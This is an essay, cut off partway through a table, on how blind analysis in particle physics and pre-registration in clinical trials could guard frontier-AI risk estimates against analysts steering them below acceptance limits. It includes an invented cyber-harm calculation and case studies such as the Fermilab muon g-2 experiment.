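# Blind analysis and pre-specified methods as defences against motivated risk estimation

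## How a risk estimate can drift towards an acceptance limit

Blind analysis and pre-specification keep analysts from steering their work, knowingly or not, towards a result they want or expect. In a blind analysis, analysts settle the method before they see the result, or before they see something they would need to interpret it. Under pre-specification, they write the method down before they know what results it will produce. Particle physicists use blind analysis, medical researchers register clinical trials before the trials begin, and some regulators specify how a company must calculate a risk before anyone knows the answer. Estimates of the risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) may need similar protection, because the companies that build these systems often produce the estimates too and benefit when the estimates are low.

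A *risk estimate* is a probability or expected size of harm that an analyst calculates from a model, data and judgement. An *acceptance limit* is the level of estimated risk above which a company may not train, deploy or continue using a system. Older industries have many such limits, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call risk thresholds. In American aviation, they note, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI has few such limits so far. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. They list tying acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem.

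The *analyst's choices* are the decisions about data, model, parameters and reporting that lead from the evidence to the estimate, and on which competent analysts could reasonably differ. In *motivated estimation*, the wish for a particular result shapes those choices. This can happen without dishonesty, and without the analyst noticing. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, by Klein and Roodman, quotes a 1932 paper on the electron in which the physicist Frank Dunnington warned that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value". He added that nobody can alter the phenomenon, but one can look for corrections that move the answer in the desired direction.

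### Four small reductions

The following example is invented. A developer wants to release a model that could help criminals break into company networks. Its analysts estimate the extra loss per year by multiplying four numbers:

200 attackers × 0.20 who use the model × 0.05 added chance of success × $10 million per success = $20 million

The risk estimate exceeds the acceptance limit of $10 million, so the developer is not allowed to release the model. The analysts review their inputs and find a defensible reason to lower each one by 20%.

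| Input | First value | Revised value | Reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 200 | 160 | Some groups appear in the records under two names |
| Share who use the model | 0.20 | 0.16 | Some attackers will prefer other tools |
| Added chance of success | 0.05 | 0.04 | Real networks have better defences than test networks |
| Loss per success | $10 million | $8 million | Victims recover some of the loss from backups |
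| Extra loss per year | $20 million | $8.2 million | |

Because the reductions multiply, four cuts of 20% leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the original figure, and the model's estimate is now under the limit. Three cuts would have left $10.2 million, slightly over the limit.

A reviewer who checked each row separately would find little to object to, but it is suspicious that all four revisions went down. The analysts could have found equally good reasons to raise the inputs, since records miss some groups altogether, a popular model draws more users, attackers improve with practice and victims under-report their losses. Raising each input by 20% gives about $41 million. If chance alone decided the direction of each revision, all four would go down one time in sixteen, which justifies some suspicion but doesn't prove bias.

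Real risk models have the same structure but less certain inputs. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate cyber harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then adding the results for several kinds of attacker. They state that the parameter values are their own illustrative judgements. They anchor the calculation to an estimate of world cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A shift of 20% is small compared with that tenfold range.

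Other teams ask experts for the inputs. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity specialists gave a best guess for each factor, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. One model, of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, had ten factors, and each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets of judgements per expert. With more inputs, smaller changes to each can shift the result by the same amount. If ten numbers are multiplied together, cutting each by 7% roughly halves the result.

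Analysts also choose how to structure the estimate. An "added" chance of success depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. An analyst who measures against last year's model will usually find a smaller increase than one who measures against a world without AI. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window suits the business cycle but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

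### Where knowledge of the result enters

This flexibility would not bias an estimate in a particular direction if the analysts made their choices without knowing the current total. Klein and Roodman describe three points at which such knowledge can bias a physics result, and each has a close counterpart in risk estimation.

Seeing the result can affect the choice of inputs. Physicists select their data with cuts, which are requirements that a recorded event must meet before it counts. Often a wide range of cut values is equally good by any test of quality, but the result changes slightly with the cut. An experimenter who can see it change may choose the cut that makes the result look best. Klein and Roodman calculate that with 2,500 events and ten cuts that each keep 90% of them, an average bias of 1% per cut yields an apparent signal of roughly three standard deviations. They add that even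 a 1% bias is not easy to reach by tuning cuts. The risk analyst in the invented example has much more room, since each input can move by 20% without anyone calling it wrong.

An estimate can also drift through the choice of which data to exclude. Almost any event looks odd in some way when an experimenter examines it alone, so there is nearly always a reason to drop it or keep it. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes the temptation to remove a few awkward events to get a stricter upper limit on a rare process, and the temptation to adjust the cuts to make a faint signal look stronger. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the $10 million loss per success is an average over 20 past break-ins, one of which cost $50 million. The analyst learns that this victim had kept no backups and excludes the case as unrepresentative. The average of the other 19 is $7.9 million.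 This exclusion has the same effect as the last revision in the table, even though the reason for it is true.

The decision to stop checking can also bias an estimate, and Klein and Roodman think it is probably the most common source of bias in their field. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how experimenters usually compare their result with accepted theory or other experiments, look for a bug if it disagrees, and keep finding and fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. They are right to fix real bugs, but they should stop when they are satisfied that no substantial error remains, rather than when the result agrees. In the example, the analysts look for double-counted attackers after a first answer of $20 million, but they would not have looked for missing ones after a first answer of $8 million. The final figure can therefore be too low even if every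 correction is sound, because the errors that lowered it remain.

Knowing the answer may also bias the stated uncertainty. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) makes this point about the quoted error in physics. An analyst with an estimate of $8.2 million has a reason to prefer a narrow range, since a wide one would cross the limit.

Klein and Roodman call the evidence that such bias has distorted physics circumstantial, and they note that shared techniques with a common flaw could also make successive measurements agree too well. The case for taking the bias seriously is, if anything, stronger in risk estimation. A physicist's preconception is usually an earlier value, and a later, better experiment may expose the mistake. A developer's analysts have a specific limit to get under, and their employer would like them to succeed. For rare, severe harms from AI,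 the mistake may never be corrected. Koessler and colleagues observe that there is little data from past incidents, so the estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

### What a limit set in advance does to the incentive

Koessler and colleagues favour acceptance limits partly because they help guard against this kind of bias. A company that estimates a risk before deciding what level is acceptable has a strong incentive to accept whatever it finds. In the invented example, it could say that $20 million is trivial compared with the total cost of cybercrime. It could not use that argument if the limit had already been set at $10 million. For harms that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, someone must estimate the baseline before setting a limit, but the limit is still set before anyone estimates what the new system adds.

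They also warn that a limit the company cannot change "may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates", because the company can then change only the estimate. The process is uncertain and subjective enough for a company to reach the result it wants, and the calculation gives that result some plausibility.

They think the incentive is weaker, though still perceptible, when a limit is used only to set capability thresholds. In the example, with the original values for the other three inputs, a loss of $10 million corresponds to a 2.5 percentage point increase in the chance of success, so the capability threshold should be the level of skill that produces that increase. Lowering each of those three inputs by 20% could move the threshold to the level of skill that produces a 4.9-point increase. This tuning would happen at an earlier stage, where fewer people are likely to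 look for it, and would affect every model the company tests afterwards.

Many specialists share the worry. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies may downplay risks to stay within limits scored 1.44 on average, and the paper notes that the underestimation may be intentional or unintentional. This score measures opinion, not how often companies downplay risks. The average was 0.00 on whether crossing a limit should automatically bar deployment. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours setting limits in advance because they make decisions less ad hoc. It attributes the difficulty of using risk estimates to missing data and unfamiliar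 ways of failing, and does not mention the incentive to underestimate risk.

Koessler and colleagues propose several remedies. Regulators could verify the estimates, which might mean making their own. They could require more assessors, with more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. Or they could have the company break a risk into steps and give each step to different people. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge only the step of acquiring the agent, and another only the step of releasing it. For now, the limits should inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable.

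Recalculation by a regulator, separate assessors, and limits that only inform decisions would all help, to differing degrees. A regulator who recalculated the example might get $20 million, but would then be arguing with the company over two defensible sets of numbers. Separate assessors could not steer towards a total that none of them could see, but if all four knew that a low estimate was welcome and each lowered their answer by 20%, the product would still fall from $20 million to $8.2 million. Practice has not clearly moved towards this kind of separation. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts make their first estimates independently and with written reasons, which is a real safeguard, but it shows each of them the full risk model before they begin. Letting limits only inform decisions reduces the reward for a low estimate, but does so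 by giving the company more discretion over what to do with a high one.

Later proposals address part of the problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends margins of safety to allow for uncertain estimates. A margin makes tuning harder but doesn't prevent it. The analysts must lower each input by 16% to get under $10 million, and by 29% to get under $5 million.

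Anterola and colleagues come closer, with a common minimum standard for all companies and a shared procedure for measuring against it. Their lowest cyber threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model requires extra safeguards if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The procedure specifies in advance the number of trials, the test software and the amount of text the model may process. They fix these details because two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and because a model that fails every time with one text limit may succeed with a larger one.

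This removes much of the discretion from the capability test but not from the risk estimate, because the trigger is deliberately separate from their calculation of harm in dollars. Where that calculation does matter, as in judging whether restricted access would make a capable model acceptable, the verdict depends on the chosen inputs. They also describe the standard as verifiable but not yet enforceable, since no existing body could compel the necessary audits across companies and impose consequences.

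A company can therefore fix its acceptance limit without fixing its method. The invented developer had its $10 million limit from the start and never changed it. To prevent the estimate from drifting from $20 million to $8.2 million, it would also have had to write down, before the first calculation, how it would count attackers, which break-ins it would include in the average, what baseline it would use for the added chance of success and when it would stop checking. The analysts could still have corrected a double count they found later, but the correction would have been a visible departure from the written method, and they would have had to explain why they had looked for that error and not for errors that would have raised the total.

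## Blind analysis in particle physics

Frank Dunnington warned other physicists about working towards a certain value, and in the same experiment, in 1932, he arranged not to know his own answer. He was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010), a lecture to fellow physicists, notes that earlier values of this ratio disagreed widely. The ratio is proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector, so Dunnington asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle near 340 degrees and not to tell him the exact figure. Each degree of difference from the nominal angle would change the answer by about 0.3%. He did his whole analysis with the nominal angle and measured the true one only when he was ready to publish. Until then, he could see how large a correction was, but not whether it brought his result closer to anyone else's.

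Blind analysis still follows this plan. Klein and Roodman advise hiding as little as possible, because the analysts cannot examine whatever they have hidden.

### How small choices add up to a signal

In a search for a rare process, physicists count the events that pass their cuts and compare the count with the background, the number of ordinary events they expect to pass anyway. Klein and Roodman's example of ten slightly biased cuts rests on a short formula. Let N be the number of events in the region of interest before any cuts, Aᵢ the fraction that cut i would keep in an unlimited supply of data, and A′ᵢ the fraction it keeps in this data set after the analyst has tuned it. The apparent signal, in standard deviations, is

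S = (∏ A′ᵢ/Aᵢ − 1) × √(N × ∏ Aᵢ)

With 2,500 events and ten cuts that each keep 90%, the expected background is 2,500 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 872 events. Chance alone makes this count vary by about its square root, 29.5. If tuning raises each kept fraction by 1%, from 0.900 to 0.909, the ten increases multiply to 1.01¹⁰, which adds 10.5%, or 91 events. Dividing 91 by 29.5 gives an apparent signal of 3.1 standard deviations, even though the data contain only background.

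A bias of 1% per cut is hard to reach because the number of events that survive the first cut varies by only about 15 around an average of 2,250, or 0.7%. A lucky fluctuation at the start or a region of the data where small changes in a cut have an unusually large effect would make it easier.

Oser simulated a milder case. His fictional graduate student, Igor, also has 2,500 events, with ten measured quantities for each. Igor's simulations indicate that he should keep events in which each quantity is below about 0.9, but they are too crude to distinguish 0.88 from 0.92. For each quantity he therefore picks the cut between 0.88 and 0.92 that makes the signal look largest. Oser applied this procedure to 1,000 artificial data sets that contained only background. The average apparent signal rose from zero to 1.1 standard deviations, and the share of data sets with a signal of 3 standard deviations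 rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. Igor's typical bias is much smaller than the one in Klein and Roodman's example, but he would announce a false discovery about twenty times as often as he should, even though each of his ten cuts is consistent with his simulations.

### Evidence that physicists have steered their results

The best-known suspected case of experimenter bias involves the speed of light. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 came out about 17 kilometres per second too low. The error was only 0.006% of the speed, but it was well outside the uncertainties some of the experimenters had stated. The four used different techniques, so a single faulty instrument does not explain the agreement. Klein and Roodman quote a 1957 review by R. T. Birge, who suggested that an investigator hunts for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

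Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in more recent work. They took published measurements of four quantities (the lifetimes of the neutron and of a short-lived kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes neutron decay) and asked whether each new measurement fell closer to the average at the time or to the value accepted in 2004. They used chi-squared, which is calculated by dividing each measurement's distance from the reference value by its stated uncertainty, squaring the results and adding them up. If the measurements scatter around the reference value as their uncertainties imply, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements. Chi-squared was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom around the earlier averages, and 249.7 for about 82 around the 2004 values.

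The measurements were therefore closer to the values physicists already believed than to those later found to be correct. They also scattered around both more widely than their stated uncertainties implied, which means that many of those uncertainties were too small. Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves, describe the selection as biased, and call the effect "not striking". They add that a then-unknown physical correction or a shared flaw in technique would produce the same pattern even if no experimenter had steered a result.

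Measurements that agree too closely can also raise suspicion of bias. Roodman cites 14 measurements of the ratio of two B-meson lifetimes, with a chi-squared of only 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value that low 1.5% of the time. Klein and Roodman add the global fits to solar neutrino data, with a chi-squared of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, but this is weak evidence because chance would produce a value that low about one time in five.

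Individual cases show the mechanism more clearly. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of iron for which their theory predicted the value 1. They obtained 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is 2. According to Oser, they knew about stray magnetic fields and other sources of error, but believed they had these under control once their result agreed with the theory. In the 1960s a group reported that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 meson was split in two, and theorists tried to explain the split. The group had been discarding whole runs of data in which the split did not appear. Their detector was so complex that they could always find something wrong with such a run.

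The most direct test came from a search for particles with a third of the electron's charge. In the early 1980s William Fairbank's group reported such charges on levitated niobium spheres. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that they repeat the work with unknown random numbers added to the measured charges. They did so with new data, and when they subtracted the random numbers at the end, the charges no longer clustered at one third. The same group used a similar apparatus both times, so the change in the result is hard to explain by a shared flaw in technique. One case with fresh data does not show how common the problem was.

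### What physicists hide

Around 1990, the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York looked for a long-lived neutral kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, a decay physicists do not expect under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. E791 was sensitive enough to detect one such decay in 100 billion. In a search like this, a single event can amount to a discovery, so the decision to keep or drop it can determine the conclusion.

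The team plotted each event by the combined mass of the two particles and by their sideways momentum. A true decay would have a mass near 498 MeV, the mass of the kaon, and almost no sideways momentum. The physicists drew a box around that region and did not look inside until they had chosen their cuts using events outside it. They then opened the box, found nothing and published an upper limit on how often the decay can happen.

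A hidden signal box works only if physicists know where the signal would appear and can estimate the background from events outside the box. Klein and Roodman recommend making the box somewhat larger than necessary, since the team can later shrink the signal region but cannot enlarge it without including events it has already seen. Physicists searching for a new particle of unknown mass don't know where to put the box, though the Higgs boson was a partial exception. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, data from the Large Hadron Collider up to the end of 2011 hinted at a particle of about 125 GeV, so the researchers hid that range in their new data until they had tested their model on the rest.

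Some experiments must study a signal closely to measure a number that nobody expects to be zero. They can hide the number itself. In 1985 a group at Irvine in California tested Newton's law of gravity to one part in 10,000 while knowing one of their test masses only to 1%. Someone outside the group kept the exact mass until the analysis was finished.

In most modern experiments no single component can be kept secret for so long, and the physicists hide the answer in software. The KTeV collaboration did this first, in a measurement of ε′/ε, a number that describes a small difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 standard deviations, and theoretical estimates ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15 ten-thousandths. KTeV's fitting program displayed

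ε′/ε (hidden) = (+1 or −1) × ε′/ε + C

where the program chose both the sign and the constant C at random and showed neither to the analysts. It drew C from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, far wider than the disagreement between the earlier experiments. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the true result was 20, the sign was minus and C was 45. The screen would show 25. If a better correction raised the true result to 22, the screen would show 23. The analysts would learn that the correction mattered by 2 units, which they needed to know, but not whether it had raised or lowered the result.

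KTeV had to reveal the sign early to evaluate its systematic errors, which come from the apparatus or method and do not shrink as more data arrive. It kept the constant hidden until a week before it announced the result.

An offset in the fitting program does not hide the result if analysts can see it in a graph. The BABAR experiment in California, which compared the decays of B mesons with those of their antiparticles, faced this problem because the difference between two plotted curves roughly showed the answer. BABAR flipped one curve and shifted both by a secret amount. Its analysts also could not draw the fitted curve over the data, so they judged the fit by plotting the differences between the curve and the data.

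The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada measured the flow of neutrinos from the Sun by counting the neutrons they knock loose in a tank of heavy water. Cosmic-ray muons also knock neutrons loose, so the SNO team normally discarded every event in the 20 seconds after a muon. For its second measurement, the team wanted a result independent of its first, so it left a small gap in this exclusion period and kept the gap's position and width secret. This added an unknown number of muon-made neutrons to the data, comparable to the number expected from neutrinos and almost indistinguishable from them, which hid how many of the events were real.

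Adding false events did not fully blind the analysis, because the analysts would have known that the true count was lower than the one they saw. A surprisingly low count could therefore have led them to look for missing neutrons. To prevent this, SNO also removed a secret share of all events, between 20% and 40%. After SNO took out the false events and restored the missing ones, the result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, which agreed with the 5.09 million from the first phase well within the uncertainties.

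The dark matter experiment LUX also added false events to its data, a practice known as salting. Symmetry reports that the LUX physicists rejected a hidden box because they needed to see all their data to recognise rare kinds of background.

A team can hide most of its data, develop its method on the small sample left open, and then apply the method unchanged to the rest. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, tuned one of its searches on 10% of its data and left that 10% out of the final result. Oser describes a heavy-ion experiment that seemed to have found a new particle until the team divided a new data set in this way and compared the open part with the blind part. Hiding most of the data prevents analysts from tuning their cuts to chance fluctuations, but Klein and Roodman note that by itself it prevents nothing else. The small sample must also resemble the rest, and it won't if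 the detector or the beam changes over time.

Physicists calculate the muon's magnetism from the ratio of two frequencies, one for the muon's spin and one for the strength of the magnetic field. *Muon g-2: Review of Theory and Experiment* describes how the collaboration that measured it at Brookhaven around 2000 allowed nobody to work on both frequencies. Each analyst also added a secret offset before showing intermediate results to colleagues. No member could calculate the answer until both analyses were complete and the collaboration combined them.

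### The muon's magnetism at Fermilab

The successor to the Brookhaven experiment combined several of these methods. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe by a number g. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2. The small excess, expressed as a = (g − 2)/2, depends on every kind of particle that exists, so a mismatch between measurement and prediction could reveal undiscovered particles. The Brookhaven value was higher than predicted, and in 2013 physicists moved the Brookhaven magnet to Fermilab, near Chicago, to find out whether the discrepancy was real. Anyone analysing the new data would have known two values they might expect the result to match, Brookhaven's measurement and the theorists' prediction.

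In the experiment, muons circle inside a magnetic ring 14 metres across, and the direction of their spin gradually turns relative to their direction of travel. When the muons decay they emit positrons, and detectors record more high-energy positrons when the spins point forwards. The count rises and falls about 229,000 times a second. Dividing this frequency by the one that measures the magnetic field gives the muon's magnetic anomaly, *a*.

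The detectors time the muon frequency with a master clock that has a nominal rate of 40 MHz, and Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set it to a secret rate. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the possible range as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz. A clock at 39.998 MHz would make the muon frequency look about 11 cycles per second too high. The old discrepancy with theory was about half a cycle per second, so an analyst who did not know the clock rate could not tell whether the new data confirmed it. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020), a doctoral thesis, says the clock was kept in a covered, locked crate that independent scientists checked every week.

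Five teams analysed the muon frequency, and each had a second, separate offset in its own software. According to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), each team working on the first data set chose a phrase, which a standard program scrambled into a starting point for a random number generator. The generator then supplied an offset of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a team could see how much a change of method moved its own answer, but it could not compare that answer with another team's.

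Blinding can help even when several teams analyse the data independently. Oser argues that if the first team is wrong, the second may consider its work finished as soon as it gets the same number. This is a reply to physicists, who often argue that having several teams work in parallel makes blinding unnecessary.

The unblinding took place in stages. After each team had finished and reviewers had examined its work, all five switched to a common offset, still unknown, so they could compare results. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the final data set the comparison exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses that contributed to the average. Fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze every part of the calculation, including the corrections for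 the beam and the magnetic field. According to *Highlights from muon g-2* (Charity, 2025), the rules required a unanimous vote before anyone revealed the clock rate.

In June 2025, the collaboration announced a value, based on its new and earlier data, of a = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The clock's secret frequency could have been anywhere in a range about 400 times as wide as that uncertainty.

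Fermilab's first result, reported in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the theoretical prediction of the time. Fermilab's *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly* describes how theorists later turned to a different method of calculation, which gave a value much closer to the measurement. Their 2025 recommended prediction relied on that method and agreed with the experiment. If the Fermilab analysts had steered their 2021 result towards the prediction, they would have moved it towards a value that theorists no longer recommend.

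### Blinding a calculation

The new theoretical value came from a computation, and several groups that do such computations hid their results from themselves. This matters for risk estimates, which are also calculated rather than measured.

The uncertain part of the prediction is hadronic vacuum polarisation, the effect on the muon of quarks and gluons that briefly appear and vanish around it. Theorists can infer this effect from collider measurements or compute it with lattice QCD, which simulates quarks and gluons on a grid of points in space and time. The simulation leaves analysts many choices, including how to extrapolate from a coarse grid to continuous space, how to convert the grid's units into physical ones and how to handle the noisy part of the data at long times. They make these choices knowing the measured value of the muon's magnetism.

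For *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024), the BMW/DMZ group split the effect into windows of time and multiplied each window by a secret factor. Colleagues cross-checked every step independently. Once the group had settled its procedure, a script divided out the factors, inserted the results into the manuscript and drew the graphs without anyone intervening.

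A multiplier on its own has a technical flaw: it cancels whenever analysts divide one blinded quantity by another that carries the same factor. *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2024) therefore uses a more general form,

a (blind) = α × a + β

with a secret multiplier α between 0.64 and 1.44. For most quantities β is zero. The physicists added a non-zero β where they would need to form a ratio, and also for one set of data that they had used before, presumably because anyone who remembered the earlier result could have worked out the multiplier.

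Other groups gave each team its own blinding. In *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024), five teams received the same data multiplied by different secret factors, which a script generated from the teams' names. When two teams were ready, they met to question each other's methods, and only then removed the difference between their factors. The collaboration agreed on its final method after these meetings. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) describes three teams whose data contained a secret shift that varied with time, built from an undisclosed number of fictitious energy states. Unlike a constant multiplier, such a shift also changes the shape of a curve.

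*Muon g-2: blinding for data-driven hadronic vacuum polarization* (2024) presents a similar scheme, designed by theorists who work from collider measurements. The scheme gives each type of particle reaction its own offset, with different offsets for the numbers and the graphs, so the theorists would not see the full effect of adding a new data set until the end. This is useful because the collider experiments disagree with one another, and the choice of which to include can determine whether the prediction matches the measured value.

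### Errors found after unblinding

Blinding does not prevent honest mistakes, and physicists on the Fermilab experiment made some. While preparing the final data set, they found three problems in their earlier blinded results. A slight drift in the detectors' response mattered more than they had thought, they had underestimated how much a stray magnetic field varied across the beam, and one correction contained a sign error. Fixing all three moved the first result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98. The second shift was larger than the total systematic uncertainty the collaboration now gives for that result, 78 parts per billion, but smaller than the full uncertainty, which includes random error.

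The five frequency teams could not have caught the sign error by comparing their answers, because the correction comes after their part of the calculation. Aguillard and colleagues state that they settled all three changes before unblinding the new data. They already knew the old results but not the new one, so they could not have chosen the changes to make the old results agree with it.

Under Klein and Roodman's rule, physicists may correct an error after unblinding if they describe the whole procedure and make clear which steps came after unblinding. Oser also asks that the paper give the original blind answer, explain why it is wrong, and state that the corrected answer is no longer blind. He recommends that the team write down, before unblinding, which checks it will make afterwards and what it will do about the results.

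Suppose a team forgets an obvious cut and, on opening its signal box, finds events that are plainly background. Klein and Roodman would let the team either keep the events and accept a weaker limit, or apply the missing cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics. They would prefer the team to have chosen between these options in advance. They would not let it invent a cut to remove one particular event.

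After the BMW/DMZ group had unblinded its result, concerns arose during peer review about, among other things, the particle mass it had used to set the physical scale. The group recalculated the scale from a different quantity, and its time windows with a different treatment of the grid spacing, both under new blinding. It also enlarged some uncertainties in response to referees, this time without blinding, and the paper discloses all of these changes. A later summary, *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026), claims that blinding kept the result free of any conscious or unconscious bias. That claim is too strong, because the group had already seen its first answer and knew how it compared with the experiment when it made the revisions, and a new secret factor could not remove that knowledge. The disclosure allows readers to judge how much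 this matters.

### Golub's objections

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that the technique has little place in physics, drawing mostly on Klein and Roodman's own review. He first addresses the evidence of bias, noting that the accepted values in their graphs of the four quantities jump when accuracy improves sharply. To him, this suggests the arrival of a new technique rather than copying among earlier experimenters. His reading is reasonable, and Klein and Roodman had allowed for it. However, he does not discuss the fractional charges or the split A2 peak, which a change of technique does not explain.

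Critics and defenders of blind analysis disagree about how much evidence a precaution needs. Golub considers it overkill to accept real drawbacks just to avoid a possible bias. Klein and Roodman answer that experimenter's bias differs from other errors because nobody can estimate its size. Physicists can measure the effect of a faulty detector and include it in the stated uncertainty, but they cannot measure the effect of their own wishes, so they can only prevent it. Klein and Roodman add that modern experiments are so expensive that a biased result may stand for years before anyone repeats the work.

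Golub's most practical complaint is that blinding makes systematic errors harder to study, since they often emerge only during the analysis. He cites KTeV, which had to reveal its hidden sign early. The example is fair, but KTeV revealed only the sign and kept the offset hidden, which suggests that the remedy is to hide less. Klein and Roodman also concede that no technique they describe would work where a person must judge events one at a time. They say that blinding has delayed analyses only to the extent that people checked their work more carefully before unblinding, which Oser regards as a benefit. He advises analysts to list every check they would make if the answer came out absurd, and to make all of them before seeing the answer.

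Golub also uses a story that the physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman. Richter's team was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had indicated that it happened less than once in a million decays, so they put all their effort into reducing background. Then they heard that an experiment at CERN had seen the decay at a rate of about one in ten thousand. Richter changed a setting and immediately found the signal, which had been there since the first day.

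Golub takes this to show that blinding can be a serious obstacle. Klein and Roodman agree that the danger is real for some methods, but reply that a team free to explore part of its data would not have missed so large a signal. The story is a weak argument against blinding, because nothing in it indicates that Richter's team deliberately hid anything from itself. The team overlooked the signal because an earlier result had led them not to expect it, which is the kind of influence blind analysis is meant to remove.

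Another of Golub's examples is the Irvine gravity experiment. Its physicists published the result they obtained on unblinding even though they later improved the analysis, and Golub concludes that they published a result they knew to be wrong merely because it was blind. But Klein and Roodman describe improvements, not an error. The group published both versions, so readers could see how much the result changed after the physicists knew the answer.

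Golub ends with medicine, where double-blind trials did not stop determined companies from getting the results they wanted, so journals had to require registration as well. He says physicists can still rely on character. Klein and Roodman would accept part of this, since they limit their claims to unintentional bias and say that blind analysis cannot remove intentional bias. A physicist who wanted to cheat could look inside the box, or repeat the experiment and publish only the run that came out well.

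## Pre-registration and analysis plans in clinical trials

Golub's remark about medicine concerns a problem that blinding doesn't solve. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, an inactive copy. But the company finds out when the trial ends, and if its researchers measured 20 things, they can publish only the ones that came out well. Medicine's response is pre-registration, in which researchers record what they will measure in a dated public registry before the first patient enrols. Any later changes to the record are visible.

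### One trial from registration to results

In a hypothetical trial, a company wants to show that a new pill lowers blood pressure. It plans to enrol 600 patients for 24 weeks, and a computer will randomly assign each patient to the pill or a placebo. By convention, a difference between the groups is statistically significant if a useless pill would produce one at least that large, in either direction, in fewer than 5% of trials. About half of these chance differences would favour the pill, so a useless pill would seem to work in about one trial in 40.

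A useless pill has a one in 40 chance of seeming to work only if the company makes a single comparison. Suppose the company registers its outcome as "blood pressure". The researchers could then use the upper or the lower reading, take it in the clinic or with a 24-hour monitor, take it at week 12 or week 24, and compare either the average fall or the share of patients who reach a target. These four two-way choices give 16 possible outcomes. If the 16 were unrelated, a useless pill would seem to work on at least one of them in 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or about a third, of trials. Blood pressure readings are closely related, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above one in 40.

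The company therefore names one *primary outcome*, the result that determines whether the trial has succeeded. This is the average change in the upper reading, taken in the clinic, from the start of the trial to week 24. Everything else the company measures is a secondary outcome. It makes this and its other commitments in stages.

| Step | What it fixes | Who can see it | What may still change |
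|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The design, who may enrol, and the outcomes | Anyone, including earlier versions | Any field, but each change leaves a dated version |
| Protocol | Treatment, visits, measurements and number of patients | The company, trial doctors, ethics committee and regulator; often the public only later | Most details, through dated amendments |
| Primary outcome | The result that decides success | Anyone who reads the registry | The outcome itself, if the company discloses the change and its reason |
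| Statistical analysis plan | The calculations | The company's statisticians and the regulator; usually the public only with the results | The calculations, until someone breaks the treatment code |
| Database lock | The data | The trial's data staff | Errors, if staff formally reopen the database and record why |
| Breaking of the treatment code | Which patients received the pill | The analysts | Extra analyses, which the company should label as unplanned |
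| Posted results | The reported outcomes and side effects | Anyone | Later corrections, with dates |

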